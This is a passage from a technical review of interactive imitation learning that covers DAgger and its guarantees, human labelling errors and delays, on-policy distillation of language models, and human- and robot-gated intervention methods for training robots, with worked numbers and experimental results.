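The mixing parameter $\beta$ starts at 1, then either drops straight to zero or shrinks by a constant factor each iteration, $\beta_i = p^{i-1}$. A gradual decline can help because early policies make many mistakes and reach situations that later policies will never meet. But letting the teacher act even occasionally changes the data a lot. In a drive of 600 steps with $\beta = 0.01$, the learner acts alone throughout in only $0.99^{600} \approx 0.2\%$ of runs.

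### What it guarantees

Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average disagreement between policy $\pi$ and the teacher in the situations of round $i$. Leaving aside the rounds in which the teacher also acts,

$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi).$$

The best policy can't be worse than the average one, which gives the first inequality. In the second, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the single policy that fits the pooled data best, and $\gamma_N$ is the extra error from choosing each policy before knowing which situations it will lead to. A learning rule is called *no-regret* if $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex, as it is for a linear controller with squared error and a penalty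 on large weights. A policy that fits the earlier rounds can fail in a new one only by reaching situations that the pool represents badly, and those situations then enter the pool.

Together with the bound $uT\varepsilon'$ from the analysis of recoverability, this gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, if each round has unlimited runs. For the one-minute drive with $T = 600$ and $u = 20$, that is on the order of 12,000 rounds. The experiments used 20, so the theorem is better at explaining why the method works than at saying how long to run it. As Gao and colleagues note, it makes no promise about performance with finite data.

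The guarantee also depends on the teacher being able to say what to do in any situation, including ones she would never have got into herself. Some available policy must also fit the pooled data well, because the algorithm does not itself make $\varepsilon_N$ small. With the same $T$ and $u$, an $\varepsilon_N$ of 0.01 allows an extra cost of 120. Recovery manoeuvres are often more complicated than normal driving, so the pooled data may well be harder to fit than the demonstrations alone. Somebody also has to put up with the mistakes the early policies make while collecting data.

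### Karts, Mario and handwriting

The first experiments, published in 2011, used linear learners. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person taught a controller to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image while the kart moved at constant speed round a track floating in space. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 situations. Cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were much alike and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that switches at random between the policies from different rounds, fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

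In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any button press. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario standing against a wall, and the clone had no label for that position. Under DAgger, the learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labelled the position each time, and later policies got free.

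Mario covered an average of 2,980 units of each roughly 4,250-unit stage when $\beta$ dropped to zero after the first round, and 3,030 when it halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's occasional actions freed Mario when he got stuck, which made the data more varied. This seems plausible, but 50 units is a small gain, and they picked the halving schedule as the best of nine.

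In the third experiment, the learner read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time. Looking at each letter separately, it got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always using the correct previous letter in training, raised accuracy to 83.6%. DAgger trained the learner on its own guesses for the previous letter and reached 85.5%. The teacher is the set of correct labels, which stay correct whatever the learner has guessed. The improvement is modest, presumably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

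### Why people label badly when they are not in control

A person may label actions differently when nobody acts on the labels, whereas a planner or an answer key gives the same label either way. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small quadrotor to fly between trees. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while the learner controlled its sideways velocity. After the first round, the pilot's joystick only recorded labels.

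Pilots could easily say whether the drone should go left or right, but not how far. A pilot who is steering turns until the aircraft responds enough. Pilots who were only labelling got no such feedback and often indicated too large a turn, and the learner's performance could degrade quickly once it began to copy them. Their labels also came late. When the drone suddenly turned towards a tree, the pilot needed a moment to notice and react, so the first images of the turn had labels meant for the situation just before it.

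The researchers added a line to the camera picture to show where the joystick command would send the drone, and let pilots label a replay at a third of normal speed. Pilots could also take over or force a landing to prevent a crash, but this left the most dangerous situations out of the data. After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in open woodland, where the pilot had flown over 220 metres without hitting a tree. In dense forest, it flew about 40 metres, compared with the pilot's 80. These tests compare each round with the one before, so they don't show how much the same amount of extra piloted flying would have helped.

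Letting the person's action through some of the time creates a different problem. Kelly and colleagues had people teach a car to weave between parked vehicles, and found that DAgger's learning became unstable in the later rounds. They started $\beta$ at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after every round, so in the fifth round the car still obeyed the person at a random 44% of steps. They suspect the instability arose because the steering felt delayed, which is their general objection to DAgger, but they did not measure label quality. They compare the problem to an aircraft oscillating because its pilot keeps overcorrecting.

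### Demonstrations against labelled attempts

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether labels on the learner's attempts improve a policy more than extra demonstrations when a person provides both. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more. Each also labelled 40 of the learner's own attempts over two rounds, using a mouse on half-speed video. Policies trained on all 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on the first 20 demonstrations and the 40 labelled attempts.

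Part of the difference may come from the situations themselves. The learner often pushed the arm into places where it had to back out or change direction sharply, and its predictions on held-out data were worse (off by 3.4 millimetres in arm extension, compared with 2.1). The labels were also poor. Five of the students made five further demonstrations each and then labelled recordings of them, trying to reproduce what they had just done. The correlation between label and action was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. Strange situations can't explain this mismatch, since the students were labelling their own demonstrations. Switching from a game controller to a mouse might explain some of it, so a better interface could narrow the gap.

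Simulations with a perfect teacher avoid the labelling problem. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, a linear learner did better with labelled attempts than with demonstrations. With deep decision trees, which could represent the teacher's policy, the two methods did equally well, even when a random action replaced the teacher's with probability 0.3. Random errors average out with enough data, but the drone pilots' errors were all in the same direction, so more data would only have made the learner more consistent in turning too far.

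This fits the later theory of Foster and colleagues. The linear learners in the 2011 experiments probably couldn't represent their teachers' policies, so the experiments favoured DAgger.

A learner that can represent only simple policies can also do worse with DAgger than with demonstrations alone. In another simulation by Laskey and colleagues, the DAgger learner entered a region where its mass was four times as large. It then had to fit one linear policy to both regions and never matched the teacher, while a learner trained on demonstrations stayed in the first region and matched the teacher there.

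They also prove that DAgger can settle permanently on the wrong policy. In their example, a learner faces three forks in a row and has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". Left is correct at the first fork, but anyone who chooses it slips onto the right branch a quarter of the time. After that, the teacher keeps going left on the left branch and right on the right branch. "Always left" is the better policy because it disagrees with her 0.5 times per attempt on average, while "always right" disagrees once.

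If the teacher slips in the only opening demonstration, the pool holds one "left" and two "rights", so the learner chooses "always right". Every later attempt goes down the right branch and adds another left and two rights, so "right" stays in the majority. Cloning would collect more demonstrations, and since three quarters of those are all lefts, it would end up with the better policy. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because "always right" is the best fit to the situations in the pool. The risk of this failure falls quickly with more opening demonstrations, from 25% with one to 0.04% with ten, which is a good reason not to start DAgger from a nearly untrained policy.

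### When some disagreements cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement between learner and teacher equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that a learner could therefore drive off a cliff beside the road and still have a low error rate. After it drives straight off, the teacher's label is always to keep going straight, which is very easy to predict. Over 600 steps, one wrong action followed by 599 correct predictions is an error rate of 0.17%.

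AggreVaTe, an alternative to DAgger, records the cost of actions. The learner acts up to a randomly chosen step and tries one action, and then the teacher takes over and finishes the task. The dataset stores the total cost from that step on, and the learner trains to choose actions with a low cost. Training therefore takes into account how bad it is to go off the cliff. But somebody has to measure the cost, and each attempt produces only one training example, where DAgger would get hundreds.

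AggreVaTe can also fail if the teacher is much more skilled than the learner can ever be. She may drive safely along a narrow cliff road that is shorter than the main road, so the recorded costs are lower for the cliff road. The learner then takes the cliff road and falls off, although it could have driven the main road safely.

### What labelling costs in the teacher's time

The kart ran at five decisions a second, so a lap of 1,000 situations lasts 200 seconds. Fifteen rounds of DAgger require one lap of driving and 14 laps of labelling, which take 50 minutes if the person labels at full speed. At the drone pilots' replay speed, each labelled lap takes 600 seconds, so the total is 200 + 14 × 600 = 8,600 seconds, or about 2.4 hours. In that time, the person could drive 43 laps. Since extra driven laps brought no improvement in that experiment, labelling was the better use of time even at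 the slower speed. In the study by Laskey and colleagues, however, half-speed labelling took longer per attempt and gave a worse policy.

A rough calculation shows when labelling pays. Suppose a robot task takes one minute at ten decisions a second, and resetting the scene takes another minute. A labelled attempt also needs three minutes of slow replay. A demonstration that starts from a deliberately bad position needs half a minute of extra preparation, and its first ten seconds show a recovery. Suppose the teacher is off course 1% of the time in ordinary demonstrations and the learner is off course 20% of the time. Five hours of the teacher's time would then provide the following:

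| Use of the five hours | Teacher's time per attempt | Attempts | Labelled situations | Of these, off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 2 minutes | 150 | 90,000 | 900 |
| Labelling the learner's attempts | 5 minutes | 60 | 36,000 | 7,200 |
| Demonstrations from a bad position | 2.5 minutes | 120 | 72,000 | 12,000 |

Labelling the learner's own attempts provides eight times as many off-course examples as ordinary demonstrations, but this advantage shrinks as the learner improves. A labelled attempt takes 2.5 times as long as a demonstration, so once the learner is off course less than 2.5% of the time, ordinary demonstrations provide more off-course examples per hour. This suggests labelling attempts in the early rounds and then stopping.

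On these assumptions, demonstrations that start from bad positions work best. The teacher is also in control throughout, so her actions should be more accurate. However, she has to guess which bad positions the learner will reach. Letting the learner run a few times and starting demonstrations from the places where it failed would remove most of the guesswork without any labelling.

### Teachers that are themselves models

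Labels take almost no effort to produce when the teacher is a program. The Mario planner labelled 5,000 situations in each of 20 rounds. At five decisions a second, that is 5.6 hours of play, which would have taken a person nearly 17 hours to label at a third of normal speed. The planner also has no reaction delay and, unlike a person, doesn't need to feel the controls.

Simulator teachers with full information, like those of Song and colleagues, are just as easy to query, but their labels may depend on facts the learner can't observe.

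Language models are especially convenient teachers because they can label a learner's whole answer in one pass, giving a probability for every possible next token at every position. *Distillation* means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and it traditionally used a fixed set of texts. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes the text and the teacher labels each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat distillation as imitation learning with a teacher that can be queried, and credit DAgger for the idea.

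For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L_y$ tokens written by the learner $p_S$, the objective is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\,\big\|\,p_S^{\theta}(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)\right]$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher, $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters and $y_{<n}$ is the answer up to token $n$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

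Training treats the learner's text as fixed, as DAgger treats situations, and ignores how a change in $\theta$ would change what the learner writes next time. The teacher's label is a full set of probabilities, which carries more information than a single action. Unlike DAgger, which pools old data, the method has the learner write new text for each update. Designers can replace a fraction of the learner's text with text from a fixed dataset, which plays a similar role to $\beta$.

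The order of the two models in the divergence matters when the learner is too small to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives tokens A and C a probability of 0.495 each and token B, which would be a mistake, 0.01. One possible learner gives each token a probability of one third. Another gives A 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The *forward* divergence, used in the formula above, is 0.36 for the first learner and 1.59 for the second, so minimising it favours the learner that produces B a third of the time. The *reverse* divergence, with the models swapped, is 0.91 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so minimising it favours the learner that almost always produces A and rarely produces C, which is equally good. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice of divergence depends on the task.

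The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the learners had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the learners' sizes, on-policy distillation produced 2.1 times as much improvement over the starting model as the usual kinds of distillation in summarising, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic problems. In summarising, it did better with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries than ordinary distillation did with the whole dataset. All the learners had already gone through ordinary supervised training, because the teacher's feedback is useful only if the learner's text is already good enough.

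### Compute and scores since 2025

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems typically gives a model one score per answer, while a teacher labels every token, so learning from a teacher should take much less compute. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the reverse divergence and reports reproducing the Qwen3 team's result, in which the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as independent confirmation that the method is efficient in practice.

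McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports a score of 70% on AIME'24, a competition mathematics exam, and 1,800 GPU hours compared with 17,920. Those hours differ by a factor of about ten, rather than the 30 in the headline. The hours probably come from the original Qwen3 work and the score from the replication, so they may not describe the same run. The comparison also presumably leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher beforehand.

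### Whether the labels hold up on the learner's text

A strong model still has to label text that it would not have written. *O$^2$PD* (2026) measured how well a teacher could continue a learner's partial answers on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. By itself, the teacher, with 4 billion parameters, solved 85.8% of the problems, and the learner, with 1.7 billion, solved 73.8%. The teacher's success rate fell when it continued an answer that the learner had begun, and it fell further the longer the learner's part was. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline of this kind on attempts that the learner went on to get wrong.

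These results are weaker evidence of bad labels than they first appear. Even a perfect teacher's score must eventually fall as the learner writes more of the answer, because once the learner has written all of it, the score is by definition the learner's own 73.8%, or zero on attempts that failed. A low score may also mean that the learner has already made a mistake that is hard to undo, even though the teacher's next token is still the best one available. Letting both models finish from the same point and comparing their scores would be more informative. If the teacher no longer does better than the learner, its labels are probably not worth copying.

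There is still good reason to treat late labels with caution, and several methods do so:

- *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole answer if the learner got it right and only on the opening part if not.
- *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) checks the labels for each answer against the result. It drops updates that would push the learner towards a wrong answer or away from a right one.
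- *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher first, using reinforcement learning on answers that the learner has begun, so that it gets practice at rescuing them.

The first two, and the reward in the third, need a way to check answers, which is easy in mathematics but not in most writing. Concentrating on the opening of each answer may lose little, though. *O$^2$PD* applied the loss only to the first 20% of each answer, and the two models came to agree more on the rest as well.

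In tasks with many turns, mistakes have more time to build up. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) takes the earlier turns from the teacher's recorded runs and has the learner write only the current turn. This worked better than having the learner write every turn when the gap between the two models was large. The two approaches did about equally well on search and question-answering tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable on the learner's own history. Recorded turns worked best when they came from the teacher model itself, and turns from a stronger model made the learner worse. A model, like a drone pilot, seems to give its best labels in situations close to those it would have created itself.

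## Sharing control during training

The drone pilots in the previous section labelled badly partly because the aircraft didn't respond to them. If the teacher takes control for part of each attempt, she feels the effect of her actions again. She can decide when to take over and when to hand back control, the learner can signal when it needs her, or both can act at every step.

### When the person decides

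In HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, the learner acts until the person sees it leave the set of situations she considers safe. Call that set $\mathcal{P}$. The executed action is

$$a_t = g(s_t)\,a^{\text{person}}_t + (1-g(s_t))\,a^{\text{learner}}_t, \qquad g(s_t) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t \notin \mathcal{P}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is whatever the person judges safe at the time, so it is never written down. She keeps full control until she hands it back. The steps she controlled are added to the original demonstrations, and the learner's own steps are discarded.

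To learn to weave between parked cars, the learner first cloned 10,000 of the person's actions, then had five rounds that each added about 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, where each policy drove about a kilometre. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for statistical significance, and they don't say how many people taught the policies.

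Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold for the learner's "doubt". The learner was an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, and doubt measured how much their actions differed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold at the average over the last quarter of takeovers. The trained policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

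The person has to watch all the time, even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### When the learner asks

*ThriftyDAgger* removes the need for a person to watch the learner, which instead asks for help when either novelty or risk is too high. It measures novelty by the disagreement within an ensemble, much like Kelly and colleagues' measure of doubt. Risk is one minus an estimate of the learner's chance of finishing the task, with later success counting for less. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still demand precision, such as when placing a ring over a peg.

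Designers choose how often the learner should ask for help, and this rate sets the thresholds. With a target of 1%, the learner asks when a situation would rank in the top 1% of those it has visited on either measure. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median. The gap between the two risk thresholds keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth. The policy trains only on the person's steps, but the risk estimate also uses the learner's.

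The main experiment used a simulated version of that ring-and-peg task. One person gave 30 demonstrations and then supervised each method for 10,000 steps. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that hand control to the person when they predict a large difference between the learner's action and the person's. LazyDAgger waits longer before returning control to the learner.

| Method | Takeovers per attempt | Person's actions per attempt | Success without help |
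|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

The two middle columns count only successful training attempts. The paper concludes that the learner's requests were as informative as the moments the person chose. It may be right, but the person supplied more than twice as many actions per attempt under ThriftyDAgger as under HG-DAgger, and the extra data could explain much of the 16-point gap. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human data, and the gap was only 12 successes out of 15 versus 10.

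The paper defines the person's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the number of actions in each, and $L$ is the time it takes to switch, counted in steps. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger's burden is $0.88L + 43.6$ and HG-DAgger's is $1.49L + 20.3$. ThriftyDAgger is therefore the lighter of the two only if switching costs more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

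A second study included that burden. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps. With methods in which robots request help, people also played a card-matching game between requests. ThriftyDAgger's robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, where people had no game and watched all three robots. Players found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22 times on average, and its robots completed only three tasks.

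The *Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (AIM), which Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, introduced, tries to predict when the person would have stepped in. She supervises the first two attempts as in HG-DAgger. A network $Q$ then learns a score for each action by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a^{\text{person}})+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f\,(Q(s,a^{\text{learner}})-1)^2\big]$$

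where $f$ is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. The person's actions get a score near −1, and clearly different ones get a score near +1. A further term passes high scores back to the steps that lead to them, so that the learner can ask before it makes the mistake. Without that term, success in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%. The learner asks when its score would be in the top 5% for the situations it has visited, and stops asking when its action is close enough to the person's. As in ThriftyDAgger, the policy trains only on the teacher's steps.

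Cai and colleagues gave every method 2,000 steps of the teacher's time, and counted watching as part of that time. These are the success rates:

| Task | Teacher | AIM | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in traffic | 84% | 82% | 58% | 61% | 33% |
| Finding a way through four rooms | 78% | 63% | 42% | 20% | 1% |

The teachers were trained networks, and no people took part. In the first attempts, they intervened whenever their action differed enough from the learner's, which is the rule AIM learns to predict. People seem to follow a different rule, so AIM's advantage may be smaller with them.

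Both methods also set the threshold by rank. A rank shows which of the learner's situations look worst, but not whether they are bad enough to need a person or whether a request will arrive in time to be useful. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) treats the timing of the takeover as a key factor in data quality and uses the teacher's feedback to adjust that timing.

### What an intervention tells the learner

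When a person takes over from the learner, her actions from that point on show how to recover. The takeover also suggests that something the learner did earlier was bad. If she leaves the learner alone, that suggests its actions were acceptable, though this is much weaker evidence.

A person's decision to intervene can be useful even when their correction is poor. A passenger who can't drive may still know when the car is too close to a lorry. *RLIF* (2023) trains the learner to avoid actions that provoke interventions, so the person doesn't need to be good at the task. Interventions can even conflict with the demonstrations. In a simulated landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), some interventions were responses to speeds at which the expert had flown herself. The learner then approached the landing area more slowly than the expert had.

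*Expert Intervention Learning*, an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, uses all three kinds of information. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the method counts situations without an intervention as good. It counts situations as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the person hands back control. The start of a correction therefore counts as bad, even though the person's actions in it are worth copying.

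How much silence means depends on how closely the person is watching. Suppose 20% of the learner's ten-second stretches contain a mistake. An attentive supervisor steps in on 80% of those and needlessly on 5% of the others. If she leaves a stretch alone, the chance that it contains a mistake falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 5\%.$$

If she is watching several robots and catches only 30% of the mistakes, her silence lowers the chance of a mistake only to about 16%. She may also stay out because she expects the learner to recover, or because the mistake isn't worth the effort of correcting. *MILE* (2025) criticises earlier methods for using silence without modelling why a person decides not to intervene, and proposes a model of that decision.

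The person's reaction delay makes the labels less reliable. Suppose that in a one-minute run at ten decisions a second, she takes over five times for ten steps each. She corrects 50 steps and leaves 550 alone. If she needs a second to react, the ten steps before each takeover were already wrong, but they are logged as approved. These 50 bad steps are only 9% of the uninterrupted steps, but they equal the number of corrections. They also come from the moments when the learner was getting into trouble, where it most needs good labels.

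Discarding the last second before each takeover would remove the false approvals, but it wouldn't show the learner what to do when the mistake began, because every correction starts a second later. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path until its supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may go on drifting.

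A one-second delay may also be optimistic. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. They took about five seconds on average to respond to the first mistaken step, and the slowest took almost 13. Timing began when the robot started the action, probably before anyone could see that it was wrong, so their actual reaction times were shorter. Still, at ten decisions a second, a five-second delay would put 250 bad steps into the log in the example above.

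Zhu and colleagues measured how delay affects HG-DAgger, using a trained network to teach a simulated humanoid. With the same amount of data, the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. HG-DAgger doesn't count the teacher's silence as approval, so the reward fell because late corrections were less useful, not because of false approvals.

To address this, they ask the person to rate how late she stepped in, from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). They assume that she steps in once the total error over a recent stretch exceeds her tolerance, and that a higher rating means a higher tolerance. A stretch that ended in a takeover must then have been worse than one she left alone when her tolerance was the same or lower. A network learns a cost for each action from many such pairs. They train the policy to imitate her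 corrections and to keep this cost low everywhere, including in situations where she never acted.

They tested this on a simulated motorway with human teachers and over 2,200 interventions. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats silence as approval, produced a policy that crashed or left the road in every test and covered an average of 130 units of distance. The policy from HG-DAgger, which ignores silence, covered 510 and failed in 85% of tests, and the new method's covered 928 and failed in 34%. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised runs. Without them, the new method covered 833 and failed in half the tests. At a simulated junction, it completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger did, with slightly fewer crashes. Because the developers were testing their own method, its advantage is probably a less general result than the failure of treating silence as approval.

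People seem to take over in response to a robot's recent lack of progress rather than a single bad action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. A separately trained network rated the robot's actions about as good at the moment of takeover as at other times. The difference was that the robot had made little or no progress over the preceding steps. A takeover therefore reflects the last few seconds as a whole, and a method that attributes it only to the latest action will often be wrong.

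In the same data, the corrections were worse than people's ordinary demonstrations. They also often led towards a different solution from the one the learner ended up with, such as gripping an object from the other side. Copying them exactly could leave the learner with two conflicting solutions.

### Both at once

In *BlenDAgger*, the person still decides when to step in, but the learner doesn't let go. The robot executes

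$$a_t = w_t\,a^{\text{person}}_t + (1-w_t)\,a^{\text{learner}}_t$$

where $w_t$ is the person's weight (the paper uses $\alpha = 1 - w$ for the learner's). Her weight rises when the two commands point in different directions, when the situation is unlike the training data, and when she pushes hard. The program calculates it separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths it over time. The action stored for training is the blend.

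The executed action may not be the right one to store. Suppose the person commands +1.0, the learner proposes −0.5, and her weight is fixed at 0.6. The robot executes 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = +0.4. (BlenDAgger would soon give her almost full control here, because the commands are opposed.) As with the blended steering angle earlier, storing +0.4 understates her correction if she really wanted +1.0. But she may have wanted +0.4, seen that the robot was resisting, and pushed harder until it moved as she liked. In that case, +1.0 overstates her correction and +0.4 is the correct label. Logging both commands doesn't show which label is correct, because the log would be the same in either case.

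The two mistakes have different consequences over several rounds. This comparison assumes that after each round the learner proposes exactly the last stored action. If the person wants +1.0 and the log stores the blend, the learner's proposals go from −0.5 to +0.4, +0.76 and +0.90. Each stored label falls short of +1.0, but the gap shrinks by 60% each round, so the proposals approach +1.0.

Now suppose she wants $x$, compensates for the learner's proposal $p$, and the log stores her command $c$. She picks the command that makes the robot do what she wants, so $wc + (1-w)p = x$, and therefore

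$$c - x = -\frac{1-w}{w}\,(p-x).$$

With $x = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$, the learner's proposals go from −0.5 to +1.0, 0 and +0.67. They swing back and forth across the target, and the error shrinks by a third each round. If her weight is below a half, the swings grow. In the BlenDAgger experiments, the average weight was 0.50 for experienced demonstrators and 0.43 for novices. Pooling old and new data would dampen the swings, but storing the blend is safer when people can feel the robot's response.

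The paper tested this on a simulated coffee-making task. After the first three rounds, policies trained on the blend succeeded 8%, 15% and 27% of the time, while those trained on the person's commands succeeded 0%, 5% and 23% of the time. Storing the blend helped early on, but by the third round the difference was within the variation between training runs. HG-DAgger succeeded only 5% of the time by then, so most of the benefit seems to come from how the robot moves during corrections.

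The largest gains were on two tasks with real robots. Each base policy learned from 45 demonstrations and then had five rounds of 15 corrected attempts. On scooping almonds into a bag, BlenDAgger's policy succeeded in 50% of 20 tests and HG-DAgger's in 15%. On putting a can away in a cupboard, the figures were 70% and 40%. Two of the paper's authors supplied all the corrections, and they almost certainly knew which method was theirs.

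In a separate study, 14 novices finished the tasks faster with blending and spent fewer steps intervening, but the workload they reported did not clearly differ. Policies trained on the novices' blended data did better than those trained on their full takeovers in three of four comparisons, though the improvements were smaller than with the authors' data. On the almond task, training on the novices' full takeovers reduced the policy's successes to zero.

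The real-robot tests also provided some evidence about whether a lack of intervention means that the robot is acting well. Training on the stretches where people had not intervened made the policies worse, so the researchers kept only the interventions and the original demonstrations. In simulation, they kept the stretches without interventions too. They suspect that the real robots' unassisted behaviour was of lower quality, and people had evidently let some of the bad behaviour pass without intervening.

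### Adding rewards to corrections

When a camera or a person can check whether the task succeeded, reinforcement learning can use that result as a reward and improve on imperfect corrections. Gao and colleagues recommend considering rewards when the teacher's actions are hard to obtain but outcomes can be checked.

In HIL-SERL, a prominent example that Luo, Xu and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, the robot practises and a person takes over when she sees fit. Her actions are added to the experience from which the robot learns. The method makes few assumptions about how good those actions are, because the reward eventually determines which actions the robot learns to favour. In the same year, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6 as a model that learns from experience. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite it among systems in which people steer the robot towards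 the goal.

Q-OIL, their own method, gives the learner a small bonus $b$ for steps that the person controlled. This encourages it to explore where she took it without having to copy her. The danger is that the learner will seek out the bonus. A *critic* is a network that estimates the total reward to expect after an action. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.5. With a single critic, a rescue of ten steps would be worth about 5, so getting into trouble would look better than finishing the job. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics towards the targets

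$$Q_{\text{task}}:\; r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{bonus}}:\; r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $b$ is zero for the learner's own steps. The policy improves by following $Q_{\text{bonus}}$. Because both targets look ahead with $Q_{\text{task}}$, the bonus never reaches the steps that led to the takeover. As people intervene less, the bonus matters less. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while a version without the separation got worse as the bonus grew.

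Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, while HIL-SERL's approach and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted practice. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives and needed about 30% less effort from the supervisor.

These results don't show that HIL-SERL fails in general. Teegavarapu and colleagues credit it with strong results on real robots and note that it failed within a small practice budget. They didn't develop HIL-SERL, but they were comparing it with their own method, and they chose the tasks, the budget and the settings.

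A more informative comparison is with the same learner without the bonus, which still copies the corrections and learns from rewards. Both versions started from a pretrained model for a two-armed robot. With the bonus, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 tests, compared with none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 tests, compared with 3 without the bonus. The bottle result is strong for a single pair of training runs, but the coffee bean result could easily be due to chance.

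### Choosing an arrangement

The team should first establish how quickly a mistake becomes irreversible. A car at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres during a person's one-second reaction, which is acceptable if the obstacles are 30 metres apart but not if they are 6 metres apart. If harm can happen faster than a person reacts, human takeover doesn't make training safe, even when the learner requests it, because the person still has to look up and understand the situation. In that case, the team should slow the robot down, practise in simulation, or add an automatic stop that doesn't depend on the learner.

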